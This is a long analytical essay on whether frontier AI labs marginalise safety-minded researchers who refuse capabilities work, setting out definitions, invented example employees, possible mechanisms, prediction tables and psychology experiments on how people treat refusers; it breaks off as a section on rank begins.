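# Whether AI labs marginalise safety-minded researchers who refuse capabilities work, and how to test it

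## The claim and how to state it precisely

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Their technical staff do capabilities work, which aims to make models more able, and safety work, which aims to make them controllable, well-behaved or hard to misuse. Some of these employees believe that more capable AI could lead to catastrophe. Some of them decline to do capabilities work, or argue, inside the company or in public, that it should slow down or stop.

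Critics of the labs say that safety-minded researchers who refuse capabilities work lose their say in decisions, even while the company pays them well and treats them courteously. Defenders of working at a lab answer that a dissenter inside can change things an outsider cannot. The dispute matters for where safety-minded researchers should work and how far the public can rely on a lab's own staff to restrain it. Nobody appears to have measured the effect, and a measurement would have to distinguish between the several things "marginalised" can mean.

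### Who does what, and who decides

The two kinds of work are easy to tell apart at the extremes. An engineer who speeds up the code for pretraining (the first stage of training, on huge amounts of data) does capabilities work, while a biologist who checks whether a model would help someone build a weapon does safety work.

Much of the remaining work serves both safety and capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model towards the answers people prefer when they compare several. This helps the model follow human intentions, but it was also a breakthrough for marketable chatbots, as Joe Rogero pointed out in a 2025 essay against taking jobs at the labs. Rogero's other examples include tests for dangerous capabilities, which developers can use as targets for improving models, and research into the inner workings of models, which may suggest ways to train them more cheaply.

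A recent decision at Anthropic further blurs the line between safety and capabilities work. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the next training run depends on better alignment, a researcher who improves alignment also helps that run start sooner. Someone who wants to avoid capabilities work has to decide whether this counts, so a usable definition of refusal must specify the task that the person declined.

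Few people in a lab decide the big questions. The best description of how computing power is allocated comes from Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Every one to two months, Chen and his colleague Jakub Pachocki rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet and allocate computing power according to the ranking. The research organisation had about 500 people at the time, and for nearly all of them, influencing the allocation meant persuading Chen and Pachocki. Chen also said that staff were "very creative" about striking side deals for chips.

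Releases follow a more formal process. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and top management can approve or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions and, according to OpenAI (2025), can delay a major release until the company resolves the safety concerns. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as its foundation for managing the most serious risks.

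Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. Staff experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models, and colleagues comment on it. The two officials then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or deployment may follow. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in choosing directors, normally hear of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already pose.

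Lab leaders also reassign staff. One commenter on the six-week delay, who had read Amodei's full essay, noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

All this sets a low baseline for influence. Even an ordinary pretraining engineer who has never refused anything does not decide when the next run starts. To show that refusal matters, we would therefore need to find that refusers have less say than similar colleagues who have not refused.

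### Refusal, opposition, influence and treatment

Refusal means declining to do capabilities work, whatever one thinks of people who do it. Open opposition means arguing that some or all of that work should slow or stop. People often do both, which is why the two get confused in conversation, but a person can do either without the other. The four employees here are invented.

| | Does not openly oppose capabilities work | Openly opposes capabilities work |
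|---|---|---|
| **Does capabilities work** | Henrik tunes reinforcement learning runs. He thinks the race may end badly and has told nobody at work. | Farida works on pretraining. She sends the leadership a memo asking them to postpone the next run. |
| **Refuses capabilities work** | Colette turns down a transfer to the pretraining team. She tells her manager why and never comments on colleagues who accept. | Tunde turns down the same transfer and says at a company meeting that nobody should take it. |

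Most public stories are about people like Tunde, who both refused capabilities work and spoke up. Comparing Tunde with Henrik, who did neither, cannot show whether refusing or speaking up made the difference. Comparing Colette with Henrik isolates the effect of refusing, and comparing Farida with Henrik isolates the effect of speaking up.

People like Farida exist, at least as far as speaking out goes. When an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a warning about the industry, key staff who stayed at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). People like Henrik are harder to find because, from outside, they look the same as colleagues who have no worries.

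A researcher hired for a safety team may have decided never to do capabilities work without ever having to say so. Managers cannot penalise her for a refusal they do not know about, though she may still have little influence over decisions because of the job she chose. Any study therefore has to record whether anyone asked the researcher to do capabilities work, and who heard the answer.

The claim should distinguish degrees of opposition, because mild forms have become respectable. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter asking for tools that could slow automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories, including Amodei. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Two months later, Amodei wrote in *We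 Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models. Read literally, the definition of open opposition now includes Amodei, the chief executive of a frontier lab, who has lost little, if any, influence there.

A better measure of dissent is how far a person's demand goes beyond what the leadership says at the time. By that measure, calling for a slower pace is no longer dissent at Anthropic, but calling for a stop still is, because *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Far fewer insiders have backed the stronger demand. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in October of that year that two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a statement against developing superintelligence. Others may have been afraid to sign, or few employees may have agreed with it.

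*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the mild letter's signature list, with 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Nearly a quarter of those who signed therefore withheld their names, even though their own chief executives could accept the letter. Some of them presumably feared that signing openly would harm them, which is a separate question from whether it would have.

Influence is the degree to which a person changes decisions on training, release, compute, staffing or policy, compared with what would have happened without them. An Anthropic employee argued all year for a delay and got one in November 2026, but she influenced that decision only if the company would have acted differently without her. Attending a meeting or agreeing with its outcome does not count as influence.

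Treatment means pay, job security, courtesy and working conditions. It is much easier to observe than influence, and people readily confuse the two. Anthropic's policy lets staff report breaches anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and rules out non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic (2026) later added a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. These measures protect the person who speaks and oblige the company to investigate reported breaches. But an employee who thinks that the next model is a mistake but that the policy permits it gets no more than a hearing. A lab could keep all these promises and still ignore her objection. It might also act on dissenters' objections despite treating them badly.

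### Three versions of the claim

With these terms in place, "refusers lose influence" splits into three claims, and each can be true while the others are false.

The mildest version of the claim is the role effect, in which refusers have less influence only because they do not hold the jobs in which people make decisions, not because anyone bears them ill will. For example, if the people who plan a training run decide how large it will be, someone who will not help plan it has no part in that choice. The role effect would be false if the jobs open to refusers carried as much influence as the jobs they give up. At least one safety job comes close. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI's head of preparedness sets risk thresholds and determines when a model needs restrictions, and the work feeds directly into release decisions. But that is one post in a company of thousands, and influence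 over releases does not imply influence over what the company trains next.

A stronger claim is that there is a penalty beyond role, meaning that a refuser has less influence than an equally skilled person in the same job who has not refused. For example, Colette and a colleague on her team have the same title and record, but managers consult the colleague more and act on her advice more often. The claim would be false if people like Colette still changed as many decisions as their peers, or more, after refusing.

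The role effect and the penalty add together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that people in jobs close to decisions change ten decisions a year each, and that everyone else changes two. One in five ordinary employees holds a job close to decisions, but only one in twenty refusers does. The average ordinary employee then changes 3.6 decisions a year and the average refuser 2.4, and the whole gap of 1.2 is role effect. Now suppose that refusers also change half as many decisions as colleagues in the same job. Their average drops to 1.2, and the gap doubles to 2.4, half of which is penalty. An outside observer who sees only the total gap cannot tell how much comes from each, and the remedies differ. More safety posts near the decisions would shrink the role effect but would not change how managers regard the people in them.

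A study that compares people in "the same job" can miss a penalty for refusing if it matches them by the jobs they hold afterwards. Suppose Colette later applies to lead a safety team, a post that involves no capabilities work, and managers pass her over because she once refused. Comparing her only with people in the lower job she still holds would hide that penalty. A fair comparison matches her with someone who held the same job when she refused, and follows both from then on. Posts that Colette turns down because they involve capabilities work then count towards the role effect, and posts she wanted and lost because of her refusal count towards the penalty.

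The argument discount is the claim that listeners give an argument less weight because a refuser or an open opponent makes it, regardless of that person's position in the lab. If Farida and Henrik submit identical memos with data on a flaw in a model's safeguards, and the reviewers find Henrik's more convincing, they are discounting Farida's argument. The claim would be false if the memo fared equally well under either name. It can be true even if listeners are fair, since they may reason that Farida would have opposed the run whatever the data showed.

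A discount does not always lead to a penalty. Colleagues might dismiss a refuser's views on the pace of development but still build on her research, so that she changes as many decisions as anyone else. A penalty can also occur without a discount, if managers weigh her arguments fairly when they hear them but stop inviting her to the meetings where she could make them.

### Who argues what

Of the writers on this question, Rogero addresses refusal most directly. Rogero considers a researcher who plans to join a lab, do safety research and refuse capabilities work, and writes that such plans "dramatically misunderstand the priorities and incentives of scaling labs". Rogero's objection is that most safety work at the labs itself enables or excuses further scaling, so the researcher would contribute to it even if she refused capabilities work. Rogero does not predict that the lab will force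 her onto capabilities work or punish her for declining. The objection is about the value of safety work, and it could be right even if researchers who refuse had as much influence as everyone else.

The essay's claims about influence appear elsewhere and concern safety-minded staff in general. Rogero writes that those who remain at the labs have "a tight budget of professional capital" and must use it carefully to keep their positions. If that is right, each objection makes the next one riskier, which is close to an argument discount for open opponents. Rogero also expects known whistleblowers to be "sidelined away from sensitive research" even where the law prevents a lab from firing them. That would be a clear penalty beyond role, because the lab would treat them well on paper but remove their access. But this is a forecast, and it concerns people who have disclosed something, which a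 company would consider more serious than turning down a task.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, goes further in his advice but says less about the mechanism. In an open letter in October 2026, he urged people at frontier companies who put safety first to leave (Bengio, 2026). He grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. But he argues that safety efforts at the companies are not slowing the race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with the goal of releasing the next model. He also quotes a former Anthropic researcher on colleagues who have accepted that the race is happening and keep their heads down, which describes Henrik fairly well. None of this concerns refusal, and an entire safety department can fail to slow a company even if each member has as much influence as a comparable engineer.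 Bengio also has a stake in the answer, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that builds its own AI, and he tells his readers that it needs people like them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the opposite choice in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that technology of the kind Anthropic builds destroys humanity's future in double digits, and says that no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence. He joined anyway, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He argues that a frontier lab can do useful things that outsiders cannot, such as studying frightening behaviour in its own models or setting norms for the industry, and that his own work there could do good even if the company as a whole did harm. He comes closest to discussing the refusal of capabilities work in a footnote, which says that parts of the AI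 safety community have been too fastidious about safety work that might speed up capabilities.

Carlsmith and Rogero disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rogero thinks that no newcomer will be in a position to slow a lab down, and Carlsmith is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when it would cripple its business. They disagree mostly about the value of decisions that would hurt the business less, such as what a lab publishes or how it shapes a model's character. A researcher who refuses capabilities work could easily have plenty of influence over those decisions and none over whether the next training run goes ahead, so we have to state which decisions the claim covers. Anthropic's six-week delay was a major sacrifice in a race where Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. It counts against the bleakest view of what a lab will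 do, but we can't tell from it whether any dissenter brought the delay about.

Neither Rogero nor Bengio measures anyone's influence, and Carlsmith could not have measured his own, because he wrote before starting the job. He does give reasons he might leave. A strong one would be the job keeping him from the public writing he wants to do. For now he may write freely on most subjects if he makes clear that he speaks for himself, but he needs the company's approval for anything specifically about his work there. He would also leave if he came to think that joining had been a mistake, though he thinks he would most likely leave because he had found better work elsewhere. He does not list losing influence inside the company as a separate reason, so his staying would not show that he still has it.

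## How refusal could lower or raise influence

Colette, one of the invented employees above, turned down a transfer to the pretraining team two years ago. She still gets on with her managers and earns a good salary, but they rarely ask what she thinks about the next model. Several different things could have led to this, including some that would have happened to anybody in her job. Other forces could leave a refuser at another lab with more say than before. Most of the theory comes from social psychology, economics and accounts of government rather than from frontier labs.

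### Jobs and information

When Colette turns down the transfer, Henrik takes it. He learns how the training runs work, which shortcuts cause trouble and how delays affect the project. Two years later the team needs a new lead, and he is qualified while she is not. This can happen without anyone disapproving of her. A manager with an urgent project picks people who agree to work on it, and those people accumulate experience.

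A researcher who refuses capabilities work loses influence mainly over choices the team makes early, such as a training run's data and schedule. She loses less influence over releases, where safety staff have a formal role. Giving safety staff a role in planning the run as well would reduce her loss of influence over the early choices.

In a harsher form of the same process, managers replace people because of their doubts. Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, described this in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). As the war became more critical, he wrote, loyal and energetic "can-do guys" replaced the experts, who were growing pessimistic. If a lab did this to refusers who were willing and able to do the job in question, their loss of influence would go beyond the role effect.

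Access to information often depends on a person's job too. Under OpenAI's "information tenting" system, employees can work only on projects they have clearance for. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reported that while the company was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported that the system separates even senior staff from one another and has frustrated some teams. The motive seems to be fear of theft. SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that the tightening sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that it had allegedly trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. None of these reports suggests that OpenAI withholds clearance from dissenters.

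Tenting can still hurt a refuser. She is not on the project, so she has no clearance to see the test results and cannot identify the flaw in the model. She can only warn that large training runs are dangerous in general, which the leadership has heard before. The problem may get worse as the stakes rise. Thomson noticed that the more sensitive an issue became, the more completely experts dropped out of the discussion, leaving it to busy senior generalists who skimmed briefing papers. Giving safety reviewers clearance by default would fix most of this. To tell whether a lab is penalising refusers, we would need to know whether Colette sees less than other people whose jobs require the same information.

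### Credit and resentment

Colette's standing among her colleagues also matters. In *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, Hollander (1958) proposed that group members build up a stock of good impressions, which he called idiosyncrasy credit. The size of this stock determines how far they can depart from the group's expectations before the group punishes them. Members gain credit through competence at the group's main activity and through more general qualities, such as friendliness or status elsewhere. Each departure uses up some credit, and the same departure uses up more for a marginal member than for a respected one. When the credit runs out, the group no longer regards the person as a member.

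The timing of a refusal therefore matters a good deal. An engineer who has helped to build two successful models and declines to work on the third has plenty of credit with colleagues, while a new hire who declines in her first month has almost none. She will also find it hard to earn more, because she has given up a frontier lab's main work, which is building more capable models. She could recover if her colleagues counted a good safety result as a contribution to that work.

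The effect of a refusal also depends on what the group expects of each member. A biosecurity specialist loses nothing by declining to tune pretraining code, because nobody expects it of her, but the head of pretraining would lose a lot. In Hollander's account, leaders have freedom in most things but can quickly lose credit by departing from what the group expects of their role. The group also has to believe that they sincerely want to belong, and a refusal may raise doubts about that. Nolan reported that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. A manager who believes this could easily conclude that someone who refuses capabilities work is refusing to help with safety.

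Hollander's paper is theoretical and reports no experiment, and he conceded that a single level of credit is only an approximation. Colette, for example, could be in good standing with the alignment team and in poor standing with the pretraining team. But the theory shows how the critics' claim could be true even in a friendly workplace. Credit makes colleagues more tolerant of a refusal, but Hollander warned that even abundant credit need not lead to influence, so a refuser could keep her job and her colleagues' respect without changing any decisions.

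Refusal can also hurt the people who said yes. Henrik took the transfer despite his worries. If Colette gives a moral reason for declining, he may feel judged even if she hasn't criticised anyone, and the easiest way to dismiss that judgment is to decide that she is naive or self-righteous. He may then stop asking for her opinion and forget to invite her to the planning meeting.

Colleagues probably resent a refusal most when they half agree with the refuser. That may be common at Anthropic. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that many former colleagues are terrified by the risks of the systems they are building. Colette can reduce the resentment by giving a personal reason or by telling only her manager. Psychologists have looked for such resentment in experiments, though not among AI researchers.

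### Discounting an objection without ill will

Sometimes listeners have a good reason to give an objection little weight. Suppose two critics review 1,000 proposed releases, 10% of which are unsafe. One objects to 80% of the unsafe releases and 10% of the safe ones, while the other objects to all of the unsafe releases and 90% of the safe ones.

| | Selective critic | Constant opponent |
|---|---|---|
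| Objections to the 100 unsafe releases | 80 | 100 |
| Objections to the 900 safe releases | 90 | 810 |
| All objections | 170 | 910 |
| Chance that a release is unsafe after an objection | 80/170, about 47% | 100/910, about 11% |

An objection from the selective critic raises the chance that a release is unsafe from 10% to about 47%, which would surely justify more tests. An objection from the constant opponent raises it only to about 11%. She may understand the models just as well, and she objects to every unsafe release. But her objection carries little information because she would probably have objected even if the release were safe.

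The constant opponent approves only 90 of the 1,000 releases, but all of them are safe. The selective critic approves 830, of which 20 are unsafe. A lab that stopped listening to the constant opponent altogether would miss her approvals, which are the most useful information she could give it.

This arithmetic discounts objections for being predictable, whether or not the objector refuses capabilities work. Farida works on pretraining and objects to every run, so her objections get the full discount. Colette does no capabilities work, but if she objects only when something looks unusually bad, her objections deserve as much weight as those of any other selective critic.

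She may not get that weight, because her colleagues have to guess which kind of critic she is. If they know only that she once refused a transfer, they may think she is equally likely to be a selective critic or a constant opponent. They should then expect her to object to 90% of unsafe releases and 50% of safe ones, so her objection should raise their estimate of the chance of danger to only about 17%. If she is in fact selective, she loses most of her power to persuade them because of what they believe about refusers in general.

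A record of the releases she did not oppose would correct the mistake. She can also make each objection more informative by giving a probability instead of a yes or no, or by pointing to a test that others can rerun. Evidence that others can check doesn't depend on her reputation. But checking takes time, and busy reviewers will start with the people whose complaints usually turn out to be right.

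Poor access to information increases the discount. A critic who has no evidence about a particular release will object to safe and unsafe releases equally often, so her objection leaves the chance that the release is unsafe at 10%. A lab can make a selective critic's objections uninformative just by leaving her out of the project, even if nobody intends it.

When George Ball, the US Undersecretary of State, began to express doubts about Vietnam, his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate. They asked him to make his case from time to time, and then the escalation continued. Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Everyone in the room knew what these men would say. Thomson thought such dissent had little effect, though he allowed that matters might have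 got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. Neither man had refused to do his job, so their cases are about opposition rather than refusal, and they rest on one participant's memory.

### Silence and exit

People who think their colleagues' goodwill is limited may hold back objections to preserve it. Thomson described an "effectiveness" trap, in which officials give way on one issue so that colleagues will listen to them on later ones. Colette has already lost some goodwill by refusing the transfer, so she has more reason than Henrik to keep quiet.

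This loss is hard to see in a lab's records. Suppose Colette used to raise ten objections a year and win three. Now she raises only the two she is sure of, and wins both. Her success rate has risen from 30% to 100%, but she changes a third fewer decisions. Job security alone would not solve this, since Thomson saw wealthy and famous officials stay silent for fear of losing their connection with power. Having everyone at a review write down an estimate of the risk before the discussion starts might help more, because stating a doubt would then take no special courage.

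Other refusers leave. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1970) distinguished between leaving an organisation that is going wrong (exit) and speaking up to try to put it right (voice). He argued that voice can be "fatally weakened" when the most valuable members go. One of his examples is public schools, which lose the families who care most about quality.

The lab researchers most willing to object probably have the strongest reasons to leave, and they can easily find work elsewhere. Suppose Colette and four colleagues share a concern about the next run, and three of the colleagues resign. Those who remain have fewer allies at meetings, and their concern looks more eccentric. Colette's influence falls even if every manager treats her as before. The average influence of refusers at the lab also falls if the most persuasive ones left, because the average no longer includes them.

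An easy exit can discourage voice. Writing about the United States, Hirschman asked why people would get into trouble by objecting when they could go somewhere else. He also expected people who had made great sacrifices to join a country to put off admitting their doubts, and then to speak up with unusual force. Something similar may happen to researchers who have worked for years to get into a lab. In a later article, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he wrote that he had underrated voice, because the effort of speaking up can become rewarding in itself. Someone who finds it rewarding may stay even when she is unlikely to succeed.

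Departures can also increase the influence of the people who stay. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 prompted two team leaders there, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, to publicly confirm parts of his warning. Managers who fear more resignations may also listen more closely to the remaining critics. Much depends on who fills the empty posts. If a lab replaces each departing refuser with someone who shares her worries, the number of staff with those worries stays the same.

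### How refusal could raise influence

Refusing can make a warning more believable if the refuser gives something up. Lab employees who talk about extinction face the suspicion that they are advertising their product's power. Coxon had a good answer to this because he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested (became his to keep), according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told the site that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of the company, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

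Coxon was on the pretraining team until he resigned, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reported. Resigning is different from refusing and staying, but the same reasoning applies. If Colette gives up a bonus or a promotion to stay off pretraining, her colleagues can infer that she means what she says, though not that she is right. Because the signal depends on what she gives up, a lab that treats refusers generously also makes their refusals less convincing.

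Persistence can also persuade. When a few people hold the same position for years under pressure, their colleagues can see that they are sure of it and will not compromise, and may begin to wonder whether they have a point. The British Psychological Society's *The line between conformity and resistance* suggests that such people often win admiration, perhaps because resisting the crowd is so difficult.

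This is compatible with the argument about the constant opponent, because the two apply to different questions. Someone who objects to every release tells reviewers almost nothing about whether this one is worse than the last, but she may still change their minds about how much risk a lab should accept. A critic could influence both judgments by applying the same stated standard to every release and approving those that meet it. She would probably need others to join her, though, which is another reason why departures matter.

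Refusers with rare skills can also bargain. If only three people know how to fix a fault that keeps crashing a training run, and one of them refuses, the run may have to wait. The lab may offer her concessions to stop her from joining a competitor, even if its leaders don't find her arguments convincing.

A researcher's refusal to do capabilities work hurts the lab more if she is hard to replace. Benton reports that many safety researchers at AI companies expect less conscientious people to take their place if they stop. If they are right, one person's refusal does the lab little harm, and only a joint refusal by many would give them real bargaining power. Benton also writes that the companies are racing to build AI that can improve itself. Success would make human researchers less scarce, so this source of influence may not last. A researcher who refuses can also use her bargaining power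 to gain the freedom to choose her own projects, which improves her working conditions but gives her no say in anyone else's work.

Labs also need safety staff whom outsiders trust. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* suggests that labs can use alignment work to look safety-conscious, which helps them attract idealistic engineers and avoid stricter rules. The author means this as a criticism, but this need for credibility would give refusers some influence. A known refuser would reassure recruits who share her worries, and the lab would not want her to quit in public protest. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within about two days.

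The lab may be able to get that reassurance without giving her any part in decisions. The White House where Thomson worked relied heavily on its doubters for public relations, because they seemed best able to calm other doubters. One senior colleague, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days answering critics and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. He was told to keep them away from the busy people who made the policy. A refuser who spends most of her week talking to regulators and journalists may be in the same position.

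### Other explanations for the same gap

Refusers might have less influence than their colleagues for reasons unrelated to refusal. Differences in skill could distort a comparison in either direction. Weaker engineers may turn down work they would do badly, or only the strongest may feel safe enough to say no.

Seniority makes the effect of refusal just as hard to isolate. Marks wrote of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If senior people are also more likely to refuse, refusers as a group will look influential even if each lost some influence by refusing. They will look powerless if most are recent hires, however their colleagues feel about refusal. Marks was describing concern, which many people feel without refusing anything, so we can't tell from his remark which is the case.

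Some differences in influence come from specialism. An expert on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) has less to contribute to decisions about buying chips than a pretraining engineer does, whether or not either has refused capabilities work. Tact matters too, since some people annoy their colleagues whatever the subject. Their record in earlier disagreements would help to show whether they lost influence because of the refusal or because of their manner.

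Prior views are the hardest to separate from refusal. Refusers presumably want bigger changes than their colleagues do, and bigger requests fail more often, whoever makes them. A request to delay a training run by a week is more likely to succeed than a request to cancel it. Amodei has ruled out stopping AI development, so an employee who asks Anthropic to stop will almost certainly fail, even if she works on pretraining. Tunde refuses capabilities work and opposes it openly, so the fairest comparison is with Farida, who wants the same changes but does the work.

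Another possibility is that safety teams are weak no matter who staffs them. Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would do it too much harm. In that case, a safety researcher who has never refused anything would have little more say than Colette. Replacing the refusers with more willing people would change nothing, and critics of the labs would be right that safety staff are weak but wrong about the cause.

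### What each explanation predicts

A researcher could use a lab's records to tell many of these explanations apart. For example, distance from decisions and spent credit would both slow Colette's rise, but only spent credit should keep her from leading a safety team. Discounted objections and self-censorship would barely show up in the four outcomes below, so the researcher would also have to look at who objected to what and what happened as a result.

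In the table, "peers" are people who held the same job as the refuser at the time but did not refuse, and "normal" means the same as for peers. Each row assumes that only one explanation applies. The entries are inferences from the mechanisms, not findings.

| Explanation | Promotion | Project allocation | Information access | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Could lower influence** | | | | |
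| Distance from decisions | Slower into posts with capabilities work, normal into safety posts | Fewer capabilities projects, normal choice of the rest | Less, in line with the job she now holds | Slightly more, mainly for better jobs elsewhere |
| Restricted information | Slower where a post requires knowledge of closed projects | Fewer projects that need clearance | Less, especially on sensitive projects | More after she loses access |
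| Spent credit | Slower even into safety posts, most of all for new hires | Managers give her weaker projects and less compute | Fewer informal invitations | More, especially among new hires |
| Colleagues feel judged | Slower where peers' reviews count | Teams that do the work she refused avoid her | Formal access normal, but colleagues share less | More in teams that accepted the work |
| Self-censorship | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal or fewer |
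| Exit of allies | Normal until allies leave, then slower | Her proposals win less support after they leave | Fewer informal sources after they leave | In clusters, outspoken people first |
| Discounted objections | Normal | Her own projects normal, but she changes fewer of other people's | Normal | More among frequent objectors, whether or not they refused |
| **Could raise influence** | | | | |
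| Costly refusal shows sincerity | Slower at first, then a recovery | Colleagues seek her out for safety reviews | More as trust grows | Fewer once trust grows |
| Consistent minority | Normal for years | Slow shift towards the group's priorities | Normal | Few, or the effect fades |
| Scarce skills | Normal or faster | She gets the projects she asks for | Normal or more | Few while the lab makes concessions |
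| Need for credible safety staff | Faster into visible posts | More public and policy work | Normal on releases, perhaps less on training plans | Few, because the lab tries hard to keep her |
| **Rival explanations** | | | | |
| Skill | Any gap predates the refusal | Any gap predates the refusal | No gap among equally skilled people | Depend on skill, not refusal |
| Seniority | No gap within a rank | No gap within a rank | No gap within a rank | Depend on rank and time served |
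| Specialism | No gap within a specialism | No gap within a specialism | No gap within a specialism | Depend on demand for the specialism |
| Tact | Slower for blunt people, including those who never refused | Teams avoid blunt people | Formal access normal, informal less | More among blunt people |
| Prior views | Same as for opponents who do capabilities work | Same as for those opponents | Same as for those opponents | Same as for those opponents |
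| Weak safety teams | Slower for the whole team | Little compute for the whole team | Little for the whole team | More across the whole team |

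## Experiments on people who refuse or dissent

Psychologists have often staged a refusal or a disagreement and measured how other people react. None of the experiments below involved staff at a frontier lab, and most measured whether people liked the refuser, which is weak evidence of whether she could still change a decision. But they can test parts of the explanations above, such as whether Henrik would resent Colette for turning down a transfer that he accepted.

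### Refusing what others have done

The closest laboratory match to Henrik and Colette is in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008). In three of its four experiments, participants played a detective and chose the likeliest culprit from three burglary suspects. *Resenting moral rebels* (Reinhart, 2017) describes how the researchers steered participants towards one suspect, a Black man with a criminal record and no alibi. The other two suspects were white. Participants then saw a form that seemed to come from another participant, who had either accused the Black man too or refused to choose because they found the task offensive. Participants said how much they respected this person and how much they would like them as a friend or project partner.

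The result depended on whether participants had already done the task. According to *Do-gooder derogation* (2011), a later paper on the same theme, people who had not yet made a choice preferred the refuser, while those who had just accused the Black man preferred someone who had done the same.

The remaining experiment replaced the detective task with a speech against the participant's own views. The table gives the size of each preference in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. The figures come from Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*, a critical review of the work, except for the replication's half a standard deviation, which was calculated from the replication's averages. "Unclear" means the difference did not meet the usual 5% threshold for ruling out chance.

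| Experiment | Participants | People who had done the task | Uninvolved observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech against one's own views | 60 | Preferred the obedient person by 1.19 | Preferred the refuser by 0.72 |
| Detective task | 49 | Preferred the obedient person by 0.71 (unclear) | Preferred the refuser by 0.53 (unclear) |
| Detective task, men only | 117 | Preferred the obedient person by 0.61 | No clear preference |
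| Detective task with a writing exercise | 79 recruited | Preferred the obedient person by 0.96 | Not tested |
| Replication of the row above (2015) | 75 | Preferred the obedient person by about 0.5 (unclear) | Not tested |

People who had done the task liked the refuser less in every experiment. The evidence that outsiders prefer the refuser is weaker, because only the speech experiment found a clear preference, with about 15 people in each group. Replication Index also points out that the results of the first three experiments cluster unusually close to the threshold for statistical significance. Chance alone would produce such a cluster about one time in twenty, so the researchers may have been lucky or reported their results selectively.

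Monin and colleagues thought the refuser threatened the participants' good opinion of themselves. In the men-only experiment, those who had accused the Black man expected the refuser to dislike them, which helped to explain their hostility. In the last experiment, participants who first wrote about a time when they had lived up to an important value rated the refuser much more kindly than those who first listed what they had eaten in the past two days. If the same holds at a lab, Henrik would resent Colette less when he feels secure about his own conduct.

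The 2015 replication did not reproduce the benefit of the writing exercise. Monin objected that the replicators had replaced an eight-minute essay with a short online question. This is a fair complaint, but it does not explain why participants who never did the exercise also showed weaker dislike of the refuser than in the original study. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this attempt and a 2023 student replication as failures. The 2015 result is compatible with a real but smaller effect, which 75 people were too few to detect reliably.

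Dutch researchers found more sympathy for refusers. They asked 207 students at Utrecht University, most of whom supported gay rights, to write an essay for or against those rights. Even students who had argued against their own convictions rated someone who had refused to do so as more moral, competent and sociable than someone who had refused to write in favour of gay rights. But the students never rated a person who had complied, so they may have resented the refuser a little and still preferred them to someone whose opinions they disliked. A second experiment removed the unpopular opinion by comparing the refuser with a person who could not type because of an injury, but it again included nobody who had complied.

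None of these results shows whether the refuser changed anyone's mind about the task. The public data from the 2015 replication could help a little, because Reinhart lists a variable for how happy participants were with their own choice after they had seen the other person's. If those who read a refusal were less happy with their choice, the refuser had some effect on them, even if they disliked him or her.

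### Whether rank protects a refuser

People may respond better to a refusal from a team leader than to the same refusal from a new hire. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016) tested this in *When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly*, using two staged experiments with more participants than most of Monin's.

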